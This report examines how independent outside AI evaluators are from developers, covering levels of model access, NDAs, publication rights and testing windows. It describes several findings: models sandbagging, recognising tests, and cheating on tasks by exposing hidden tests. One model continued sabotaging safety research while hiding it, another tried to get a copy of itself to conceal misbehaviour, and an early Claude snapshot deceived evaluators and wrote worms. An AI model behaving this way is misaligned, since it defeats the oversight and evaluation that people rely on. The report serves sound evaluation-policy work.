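# The independence of AI evaluators from developers: model access, non-disclosure agreements and the right to publish

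## Who tests AI models from outside, and what do they need from the developer?

External evaluators are people and organisations outside an AI company who test its models or review its claims about their safety. They examine large general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, for abilities and tendencies that could do serious harm. They look at whether a model can coach a novice through laboratory work with a dangerous virus, break into computer systems, keep running without anyone's permission, or deceive the people who supervise it.

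Developers, the companies that build the models, test for the same things, but they also want to release their products on time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the pressure this can put on safety staff to sign off early, on top of the ordinary tendency of close-knit teams to stop voicing doubts. Outsiders can correct for both, but they mostly need the developer's consent. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) says that independent evaluation today "relies on the goodwill of a small group of high-value frontier companies". The field uses "frontier" for the most capable models and the companies that make them.

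### The evaluators and their readers

The best-known nonprofit evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). It studies AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. METR says its purpose is to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of these agents.

Other organisations specialise in one kind of risk or method. Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model pursues a goal while hiding this from people. Its *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that covered deception and sabotage. SecureBio works on biological risk and built the Virology Capabilities Test, which was part of the outside testing of GPT-5. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a research lab, is the first author of AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations.

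Among government testers, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have the most experience with unreleased models. According to Brundage and colleagues, both have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

Finally, academics and journalists test models without an invitation from the developer. AfroBench, which measures how well models handle African languages, is an academic example. These testers sign no contract with the developer and need no permission to publish. However, they test the model after its release, with its safety filters on and a limit on how many questions they can send. The developer can also close their accounts, so some researchers have called for a safe harbour, a promise or law that protects good-faith testers from bans and legal action.

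Several groups use the results of outside tests. The public mostly learns of them from the press. Governments use them to judge whether a danger is real. For example, METR's *Updates* include the written testimony on incidents with AI agents that its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate in September 2026. Businesses that want to build on a model, and the insurers who might cover them, use the results because they seldom have the skill or access to test the model themselves. Developers use them too. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessors' comments led the company to change how it estimated the worst that someone could do with gpt-oss, a model it was about to release for free.

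Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators withhold from the public any details that would help an attacker, but give those details to the developer and to trusted government bodies. It also recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer so that readers can judge possible bias.

### How a tester reaches a closed model

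A trained model is a large file of numbers, called its weights. Some developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba (the maker of Qwen), publish this file for many of their models, so anyone with enough hardware can run and test them without the developer's permission. Most of the leading American models are closed, meaning the file stays on the developer's servers.

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR marks the twelve reports on OpenAI and Anthropic models "Partnership" and the three on DeepSeek or Qwen models "No company involvement".

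Outside testers reach a closed model through an API (application programming interface). The tester's program sends text to the developer's machines, which run the model on it and return the answer. The weights stay on those machines, and the developer can limit, record or cut off the traffic.

Once a closed model is released, anyone with an account can test the public version. External evaluators can carry out a pre-deployment evaluation (testing before release) only if the developer gives them access. An invited evaluator is an external evaluator to whom the developer gives access that the public lacks.

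Invited evaluators may ask for more than a connection to a model, and they care which version they get. Developers save copies of a large model, called checkpoints, during training. An early checkpoint can behave differently from the model that is finally released, so finding no problems in the checkpoint does not show that the released model has none. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies on safety, that outside testers of its o3 model received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

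Testers also often ask for the raw chain of thought, the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer. Developers usually show the public only a summary of it or nothing. Testers may need the full text to interpret a result. If a model fails to write a working piece of attack software, it may lack the skill, it may have refused, or it may have noticed the test and failed on purpose (known as sandbagging). All three can look alike in the final answer. OpenAI says it gave several organisations direct access to the chain of thought so that they could catch sandbagging and scheming that might not show up anywhere else.

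In return, the developer normally asks for a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the evaluator from revealing information the developer treats as confidential. All of OpenAI's outside assessors sign one.

### Depth, timing and what the evaluator may say

A developer therefore controls three aspects of an invited evaluation. The first is how much the evaluator can see or use, from ordinary outputs to the model's internal workings, training records and staff. At the upper end of this range, embedded evaluators work inside the company with some of an employee's access, as METR staff began to do at Anthropic in October 2026. The second is timing: how long before release the testing starts, how many days it lasts, and which checkpoint is ready by then. The third is what the evaluator may say afterwards. Kalkar and colleagues would add that the developer usually decides who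 does the testing and who pays for it.

Developers have reasons to keep control over access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues for more access but acknowledges that it carries risks. A tester who can see the probabilities a model gives to each possible next word may be able to work out its size and design, which are trade secrets. A version with no safety training would be useful to a criminal if the access leaked. Supervising testers also takes time from staff who are busy with a launch. The paper argues that other industries manage similar risks with temporary accounts, activity logs and NDAs. That seems right for most kinds of access, but it leaves open who should decide when the safeguards are good enough, a decision the developer currently makes.

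### One evaluation, from first email to report

In a hypothetical case, a small nonprofit wants to know whether a forthcoming model could copy itself to an outside server and keep running there. In March, it asks the developer to let it test the model before release. The developer can refuse at once or not reply, and the public will probably never learn that the nonprofit asked.

This developer is interested, so lawyers on both sides draw up a contract, mostly from scratch because few standard terms exist. The nonprofit wants to study what the model can do and how closely the developer monitors the copies its own engineers use. The developer agrees to the first request and declines the second. The contract also sets the terms of publication, before either side has seen any results.

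In late April the nonprofit receives API access to a model close to the planned product, safety filters included. Only the few researchers on the project know about the access, and they refer to the model by a codename, a way of working with unreleased models that METR (2026) describes. They ask for a version without the filters. The developer can refuse, or it can agree and take a week to provide one. OpenAI says that by default it shares models "intended to be public or production-ready" and gives deeper access where the evaluation requires it, which leaves OpenAI to judge what the evaluation requires.

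Outside evaluators may need to read a model's raw chain of thought to understand why it failed a task. Suppose a model completes most of the steps needed to copy itself but stops at the same point in every run. If the developer refuses access to the chain of thought, the researchers cannot tell whether the model was unable or unwilling to continue. They can report only that it did not copy itself, which is a much weaker finding than that it could not. Evaluators may also ask whether the developer's own tests gave the same result. The developer may share the full results, offer only a one-sentence assurance, or provide nothing. OpenAI once gave METR such an assurance, stating that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

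With four working days left, the developer sends a new checkpoint that is noticeably better at using computers. The nonprofit asks for two more weeks to repeat all its tests, but the developer refuses because the launch date is fixed. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators on short schedules usually lack the time even to re-run tests that failed.

The nonprofit sends the developer a draft of its report. Depending on the contract, the developer may have publication approval, which lets it block the whole report, or a redaction right, which only lets it remove particular facts. Some arrangements also allow a silent exit, where the developer can leave the assessment without the evaluator telling anyone that the developer took part. In this case, the developer cuts two paragraphs about training and approves the rest. A short summary appears in the system card, the document a developer publishes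 alongside a new model, and the nonprofit posts the longer version on its own site with a note on what it could not examine. The model goes on sale that same day. The contract does not require the developer to wait for the findings or act on them.

In the autumn the nonprofit hears of a successor model and writes again. The developer is free not to answer.

### Four senses of independence

Whether the nonprofit in this story was independent depends on what "independent" means. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) asks whether evaluators can choose their targets without approval, publish without restriction, continue their work from one model release to the next, and try to make a model misbehave without risking their access. Together with the question of who pays, these criteria give four senses of independence: freedom to choose the questions, financial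 independence, freedom to publish, and protection from losing access.

Being free to choose what to test is less useful to an evaluator who cannot run the tests. Adan and colleagues describe a 2025 joint exercise by government institutes in which Kenyan researchers designed new tasks on fraud and phishing and prepared test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. The published record does not show Kenya running a model at any point, so it is unclear whether the Kenyan team could have repeated the tests alone.

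Evaluators disagree about whether they can take developers' money and remain independent. METR accepts no payment from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, although it uses large amounts of free model access that the companies supply. Apollo Research, by contrast, says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay, that it generally asks clients to pay market rates, and that it turns down any work where the fee depends on the result. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, also on the condition that payment doesn't depend on the result.

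Evaluators can also have personal and professional ties to developers. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the companies. One of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people from the leading labs are well placed to judge what models can do.

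An evaluator may be free to publish its conclusions but not all the evidence for them. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk and tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

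An evaluator protected from losing access can report something unwelcome and still get the next model. Evaluators can lack this protection even if they are financially independent and free to publish. In early 2026, METR studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI without taking money from them or giving them the right to approve the public report. Yet METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and that this affected how it ran the study. METR let every company withdraw silently and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. Its donors could not have solved this problem, because the study needed unreleased models and their raw chains of thought, which only the four companies could supply.

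## How does the depth of access change what evaluators can find?

An outside evaluator can miss a dangerous ability that a model has (a false negative), or report an ability that the model lacks or overstate one that it has (a false positive). Deeper access can reduce both kinds of error, and recent tests of OpenAI's models include an example of each.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a case in which deeper access prevented a false negative. One of its tasks asks a model to design genetic sequences that get past the screening software of companies that make DNA to order. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI planned to launch refused. OpenAI had also supplied a "railfree" version, which has no safety filters and no training to refuse. That version set a record on the task, and on most attempts it found a known method that defeats one commercial screening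 program, although the method would be inconvenient for a criminal to use. If SecureBio had tested only the launch version, it would have recorded a refusal without learning what the model could do. That ability matters because users can sometimes get past refusals. When SecureBio tested the safeguards after a limited release, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%.

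The false positive involves METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability. To measure task length, METR mostly times skilled professionals whom it pays to do the tasks. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The fitted chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The time horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do.

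METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the work. Without credit for those runs, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). The correction depended on people reading what the model had done. Special access makes this easier, but an evaluator without it could do a good part of the reading.

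### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues separate three things a developer can give evaluators: access to the model, information about it, and time. They divide model access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, and combine each with a matching amount of information to make three access levels, AL1 to AL3. They propose at least 20 business days for the lower two levels and more for AL3, and match all three levels to the wording of an EU code of practice.

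| Level | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can do with it | Errors it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | The model's answers and raw chain of thought, several checkpoints, a version without refusals, a switch for the safety filters; the developer's brief statements about its own tests | Find obvious weaknesses; tell a refusal from an inability | False negatives that come from refusals and filters |
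| AL2 (grey-box) | Also the probability of each possible next word, the ability to train the model further on the evaluator's own data, and the safety filters' responses; detailed descriptions of the developer's test methods | Estimate rare behaviour from fewer runs; draw out abilities that ordinary prompts miss | False negatives from weak prompting; errors in both directions from small samples |
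| AL3 (white-box) | Also the model's internal calculations, with the power to change them; full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | Look for signs of deception inside the model; attack it from within; check the developer's own results | False negatives where no prompt reveals the behaviour |

The word probabilities at AL2 let a tester measure how often a model gives an answer that is too rare to find reliably by repeated asking. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With the probabilities, the tester can calculate the answer's rate almost at once by multiplying together the probabilities of its successive words. The method works only for answers that the tester can write down in advance.

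Safety training can make a model unlikely to show a dangerous ability without removing it, and brief fine-tuning (further training) on well-chosen examples can bring the ability back. At AL3 the tester can also read activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, and gradients, which measure how small changes inside the model would alter its output. Charnock and colleagues give backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, as a problem that calls for this access. Testers with black-box access would struggle to find a backdoor even if they had the entire training dataset.

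Most of the evidence on how much better white-box testing is in practice comes from open models. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried it on a closed model. Outside testers had received individual parts of AL2 at various times, and they considered the whole of AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, reports strong results from black-box methods, but its main criticism is that they do not explain failures. For example, a tester may find that threatening a model with deletion gets past its safeguards, but not learn which part of the model failed or how to fix it.

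The limits of black-box testing matter more when the goal is to show that a model is safe. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming. Because the model might have underperformed on purpose, the reviewers treat its test scores as a lower bound on its abilities. They add that engineers of systems that could cause severe harm typically have to show failure rates of around one in a billion, and that no known method can demonstrate this for conventional systems through black-box testing alone.

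Some false negatives occur because the evaluator runs the model badly. A model that works on long tasks needs a harness, the software that gives it tools and keeps track of its progress. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier work to save space, so a harness without that feature would understate its ability. OpenAI now advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models. This advice is useful, but evaluators should check it. In November 2025, METR tried OpenAI's own Codex harness on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and got a time horizon below an hour, compared with roughly two hours and 40 minutes with METR's usual setup, though the task sets were not identical.

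### GPT-5: reading the reasoning and asking the developer

METR's August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 is an early case of an evaluator using both a model's raw reasoning and confidential background information. METR estimated that the model's reasoning version had a time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes (95% confidence interval 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes), compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for OpenAI's earlier o3. METR could not have ruled out from the time horizon alone that GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming.

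OpenAI let METR read GPT-5's reasoning in some of the tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), METR used another AI model to search 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. People reading the text by hand found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned that it was being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of test it thought it was in, which the automated search had not been looking for. In one run it correctly named both METR and the task, "Fix Embedding", while in others it named the wrong organisation.

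METR also sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions that it could not settle by testing the model. OpenAI answered that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR needed to know about training pressure because a developer that penalises suspicious reasoning may teach a model to leave it out of the text, and its absence would then be weak evidence that the model had none. OpenAI also said that METR's measurements fitted the trend it expected from the growth in training, and that it had no particular reason to think the reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume. It said it knew of no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve performance.

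METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes both kinds of access as useful. The search through the reasoning helped METR judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, and caught many cases of cheating. The checklist raised METR's confidence that these results were not misleading. But that confidence depends on OpenAI's honesty. When OpenAI answered a similar checklist for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later, METR wrote that it had assumed the answers were true without independently verifying them. A checklist is still better than none, because a company takes a risk by lying in a written answer.

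Apollo Research also had limited access to GPT-5's reasoning, and tested a version without refusal training. In scenarios Apollo designed to provoke deception, the normal version acted deceptively in about 4% of runs and the other version in 28%. A tester with only the public model would have seen the lower figure and could not have told how much safety training had reduced it.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: more access, less certainty

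For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received:

- the final checkpoint and a railfree version, both through an API;
- API access to the model with its raw chain of thought;
- a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex harness;
- updated answers to a questionnaire that METR had used in its earlier study of four companies.

All of METR's access to the model itself was still black-box under Charnock and colleagues' scheme, because METR could read the text the model produced but not inspect its internal computations.

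METR's time-horizon test of GPT-5.6 Sol did not produce a usable number because the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. It detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted concealed source code that set out the expected answer.

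| How METR scored the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The range is so wide because METR has few very long tasks. If a model succeeds at nearly all of them, METR has little data for estimating the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50%. Excluding the cheating runs also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR warns on its time-horizon page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The same scoring decision mattered much less for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had 14 cheating runs, lowering the estimate only from 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes.

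METR does not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not fully automate AI research. Deeper access could not make up for a shortage of hard tasks, so METR based this judgment, its main conclusion about ability, on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

The access was more useful for learning about the model's behaviour and about OpenAI. The company told METR about incidents during its internal use of the model, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found this partly reassuring, because monitoring that could catch such open misconduct would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. But METR added that a future model with fewer visible faults might worry it more, because that model might have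 learned to avoid detection. METR said it could not check for this in an ordinary pre-deployment evaluation, which does not include deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Access to the model's raw reasoning made an even clearer difference in a UK AISI test reported in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). UK AISI placed GPT-5.6 Sol partway through a job in which sabotage of safety research had already begun, and the model actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs. In 76% of those cases, it discussed the sabotage in its reasoning but did not disclose it to the user. In a separate test of hidden misconduct, monitors that saw only the model's actions were much less reliable than monitors that could read its reasoning. UK AISI could not cleanly compare the model with GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4 because it had the full chain of thought only for GPT-5.6 Sol.

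With public access alone, METR could probably have estimated these models' time horizons after release and caught much of the cheating from their actions. It could not have searched GPT-5's raw reasoning for sandbagging or found the passage in which the model named the test. It also could not have learned what pressures OpenAI applied in training or which incidents its staff had caught. UK AISI could not have found that the model was concealing sabotage it had discussed in its reasoning, and SecureBio would have had no score for the task that the launch version refused.

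### When the model recognises the test

Reading a model's raw reasoning helps evaluators only if the model writes down what affects its behaviour. This is why evaluation awareness, where a model detects a test and behaves differently because of it, has become central to arguments about access. A model that behaves well only in tests would pass a safety evaluation and still be dangerous in use.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) argues that evaluators now need to see inside models for this reason. Its best evidence is an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages about being in a test, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, the result is stronger evidence than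 a correlation between mentioning a test and behaving well. They could not have made these edits with ordinary black-box access.

Apollo then argues that reading a model's written reasoning is not enough. Anthropic examined the internals of its model Mythos Preview and found signs that it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its text, at a rate of 6.5%. The model openly mentioned a test at a rate of only 0.8%. If the internal measurements are right, a tester who read only the chain of thought would have missed most of this awareness. Anthropic's own staff produced the figures using access that outside evaluators lacked, so outsiders could not readily check them.

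In Apollo's tests, 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that the model might be in an alignment test, down from 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. OpenAI's system card acknowledges that the model may have been less aware of the tests, or that its awareness may have become harder to see. Reading more of the same reasoning cannot settle which is true. Even visible awareness can make results hard to interpret. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, Apollo found so much awareness in early checkpoints of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 that it thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

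Evaluators with access to a model's internals may be able to counteract its awareness of being tested, as well as detect it. In activation steering, researchers change a model's internal calculations while it runs, for example to weaken whatever represents "this is a test". Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to write code in a distinctive style more often when it detected an evaluation. Steering made it behave in tests as it would in normal use. Because the researchers had deliberately trained in a harmless quirk, the result shows that the method can work but doesn't establish that it would work on a model that conceals harmful behaviour. When Anthropic inhibited similar internal signals in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

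Apollo asks developers to give outside evaluators raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. It also wants parity with a company's own testers. If they use steering, outsiders should get an equivalent tool unless the company can show that outsiders don't need it. Apollo has an interest in this, since it sells evaluations and would be one of the organisations to receive the access. But others also think evaluators need more access. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says that Apollo, METR and CAISI all lack the time and access for rigorous testing.

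Two findings complicate the argument for access to internals. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring awareness in open models and found that the results were barely correlated. A low reading from a tool that inspects activations therefore does not show that a model is unaware in every sense, and steering against one signal may leave the others unchanged. The second finding comes from OpenAI, which replayed past ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-5.6 Sol write the final reply. In these replays the model almost never reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it, though this result covers only what the model wrote down. More realistic tests may reduce the need for access to internals, but this kind requires users' conversations, which the developer holds and outsiders do not.

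### What deep access costs the developer

Developers fear theft, leaks, misuse and lost staff time, and the evidence for these costs varies a great deal.

The best documented risk is that word probabilities can reveal secrets of a model's design. Charnock and colleagues base this claim on a 2024 paper by Nicholas Carlini and others, *Stealing part of a production language model*. They say that access to activations and gradients increases the danger and could let someone recover the model's weights. For a full-sized commercial model, this possibility is inferred from research, and they give no example of an evaluator doing it.

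Misuse of a railfree model is also a well-founded worry. SecureBio's record score on DNA screening is as good a reason to guard that version closely as it is to give it to evaluators. The worry about leaks by evaluators is less well supported. Charnock and colleagues call leaks unlikely and cite no case involving an AI evaluator. They also mention that evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Their list of security risks includes damage to a company's reputation if worrying behaviour became public. That is hard to accept as a reason for secrecy, since the purpose of the evaluation is to find such behaviour.

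Most of those who have replied accept the risk and propose ways to contain it. The developer can run the internal tools through an API, so that the evaluator sees activations but never holds the weights. For the most sensitive material, Charnock and colleagues point to practices in other industries, such as secure reading rooms, escorts, background checks and a ban on wireless connections for visitors' devices. A developer can also vary the level of access, granting AL1 for minor updates and AL3 for models whose release depends on the result. RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, drew up a matrix of access types and risks after workshops with experts, including staff from leading AI companies. The matrix is based more on informed judgement than on recorded incidents.

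*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* offers a more technical reply. It claims that developers will not open up their models' internals because of trade secrets, and proposes running the tests on secure hardware that gives evaluators the signals they need, hides the raw weights and limits how much data can leave. This would address theft more directly than a contract does. But Charnock and colleagues caution that such privacy-preserving tools probably need to become more efficient and less burdensome before companies can rely on them at scale.

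Giving evaluators access takes developers' staff time, but Charnock and colleagues don't estimate how much. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had to provide special versions of the model, answer METR's questionnaire, write a setup guide and have its legal and communications staff review the report. It has still made raw reasoning available to METR and Apollo since GPT-5, which suggests that it finds that part of the work manageable. Access to activations would require new tools and closer supervision, and developers have so far offered no evidence for their estimate of that expense.

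## How does the timing of access change what evaluators can find?

An evaluator with deep access to a model can still miss a danger if the access comes at the wrong time. The developer may allow too few days for proper tests, or hand over an early checkpoint that differs from the model it later releases. The results may also arrive after the developer has decided to release the model.

### Too few days

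OpenAI gave METR its o1-preview model on 3 September 2024, nine days before launch, and METR finished testing on 9 September. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects these and similar dates from system cards and METR's reports. In those few days, METR made small improvements to the harness, and the model's scores rose substantially. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable too. METR found that o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini did not exceed the best public model it had tested, but it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". Anyone deciding whether a model is safe needs that upper bound. To get closer to it, METR would have had to keep working on the harness until further changes stopped helping.

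A short schedule can also leave no time for new tests. Anthropic gave Apollo Research checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026 and released the model on 5 February. The model recognised Apollo's tests so often that Apollo needed further experiments. It expected these to take a significant amount of time, so it declined to give any formal assessment. UK AISI had three working days with the same model, and CAISI had a week.

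The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for evaluating most serious risks, and AEF-1 gives the same figure for substantially new systems. Among recent models, GPT-5 came closest to this. METR received its first checkpoint of the model on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the release on 7 August, and spent three weeks on the evaluation.

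The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days (summarised in Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). The newspaper had spoken to eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside (TechBriefly, 2025, *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns*). GPT-4 had gone through six months of testing, whereas testers of the forthcoming o3 had only days. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*).

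Five days after Chivers's summary, OpenAI (2025) published the system card for o3 and o4-mini, in which it reported that METR worked on the two models for 15 days. METR said three weeks, which would be the same period if OpenAI was counting working days. So at least one outside tester, METR, had more than a few days, and more than the six it had with o1-preview. The large drop appears only in the comparison with GPT-4, for which OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before launch. The eight people may still have been right about their own work, since some were staff and others may have been testing for different risks.

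### An early checkpoint

Anthropic hired Apollo to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception before the model's release in May 2025. Apollo found that the snapshot used strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. In some runs it tried to write self-propagating worms or left hidden notes for future copies of itself, although Apollo thought these efforts would probably have failed in practice. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot publicly or internally.

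Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests and called the increase over its previous model "highly concerning". It attributed the results largely to the snapshot obeying harmful system prompts too readily, a fault it had not yet fixed. System prompts are the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins, and most of Apollo's tests used ones that told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost". Anthropic then released a later version without having results from Apollo's tests on that version. It judged from similar scenarios in its own auditing tool that the final model behaved roughly like others already in use.

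Apollo's outside assessment covers a version that the public never received, so readers have only Anthropic's judgement about the released model. That judgement may well have been right, but repeating Apollo's tests on the final version would have been the obvious way to check it.

The early snapshot of Opus 4 probably made the released model look more dangerous than it was, whereas an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview made that model look weaker. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, on which the early checkpoint scored close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic's partners received on 7 April 2026 was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), compared with about three months for GPT-5.5. Some sceptics had called the two models equal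 based on scores from the early checkpoint. Others had relied on benchmarks that were too easy for both models to show a difference between them.

METR also tested an early version of Mythos Preview in a limited window in March 2026. It estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. This figure may well be too low for the version that partners used, although cybersecurity scores do not translate directly into time horizons.

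OpenAI says its checkpoints are nearly identical to the final models, but a former technical employee told the Financial Times that testing checkpoints instead of final models is bad practice. Each could be right about some models, and outsiders can only check whether a checkpoint matches the final model by testing both. OpenAI gave outside testers both versions of o3, but METR evaluated earlier checkpoints.

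Testing only the finished model would create a different problem, because outsiders can give only limited assurances from tests of a fully trained model, as OpenAI's summary of METR's o3 report acknowledges. The summary adds that testing during development may be important. Evaluators need access to an early checkpoint, so that the developer has time to fix what they find, and to the final version, so that they can repeat the tests and see whether the fixes worked.

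### Results after the decision

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and soon offered it to all its free users. A spokesperson later told TIME that Google had shared the model with UK AISI only after releasing it. Google published no safety report at the time, explaining that the release was "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, who led the product, said the company had already run safety tests and would publish a model card at the full launch. The card came out 22 days after the release. On 28 April, Google added details of specific evaluations and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

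That August, 60 British parliamentarians called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" in an open letter (Fortune, 2025). Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that UK AISI had tested the model. That is true, but UK AISI's results could not have affected the decision to release it in March. A limited trial can be a sensible way to find faults, but a release to hundreds of millions of people does not seem limited.

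Outside testers were still testing OpenAI's GPT-4o in late June 2024, although the company had launched it on 13 May. Findings made after launch can still prompt a developer to add safeguards or withdraw a model, but people will already have been using it.

The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol went better. METR had the final checkpoint and published its findings (METR, 2026) on 26 June, the day OpenAI gave the model to its first "trusted partners", according to R&D World. OpenAI published the system card two weeks later.

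### Testing windows from 2023 to 2026

The table lists evaluations with a confirmed date, version or length of access. Many of the figures come from miclchen, who used an AI model for the research and spot-checked its work. A dash means the source gives no figure.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Testing time | Version tested | Timing relative to release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | — | Pre-release models | Recruitment began about 7 months before | miclchen |
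| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days | o1-preview | Testing ended 3 days before | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint | Access began a week before | METR, miclchen |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March 2025 | UK AISI | — | — | Access began after release | TIME |
| o3 and o4-mini, 16 April 2025 | METR | 15 days | Earlier checkpoints | Results in the launch-day system card | OpenAI |
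| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Apollo Research | — | Early snapshot | Results before; no repeat on the final model | Anthropic |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | First checkpoint on 10 July | Preliminary results 6 days before | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | Under a week | Early snapshot | Access began 7 days before | miclchen |
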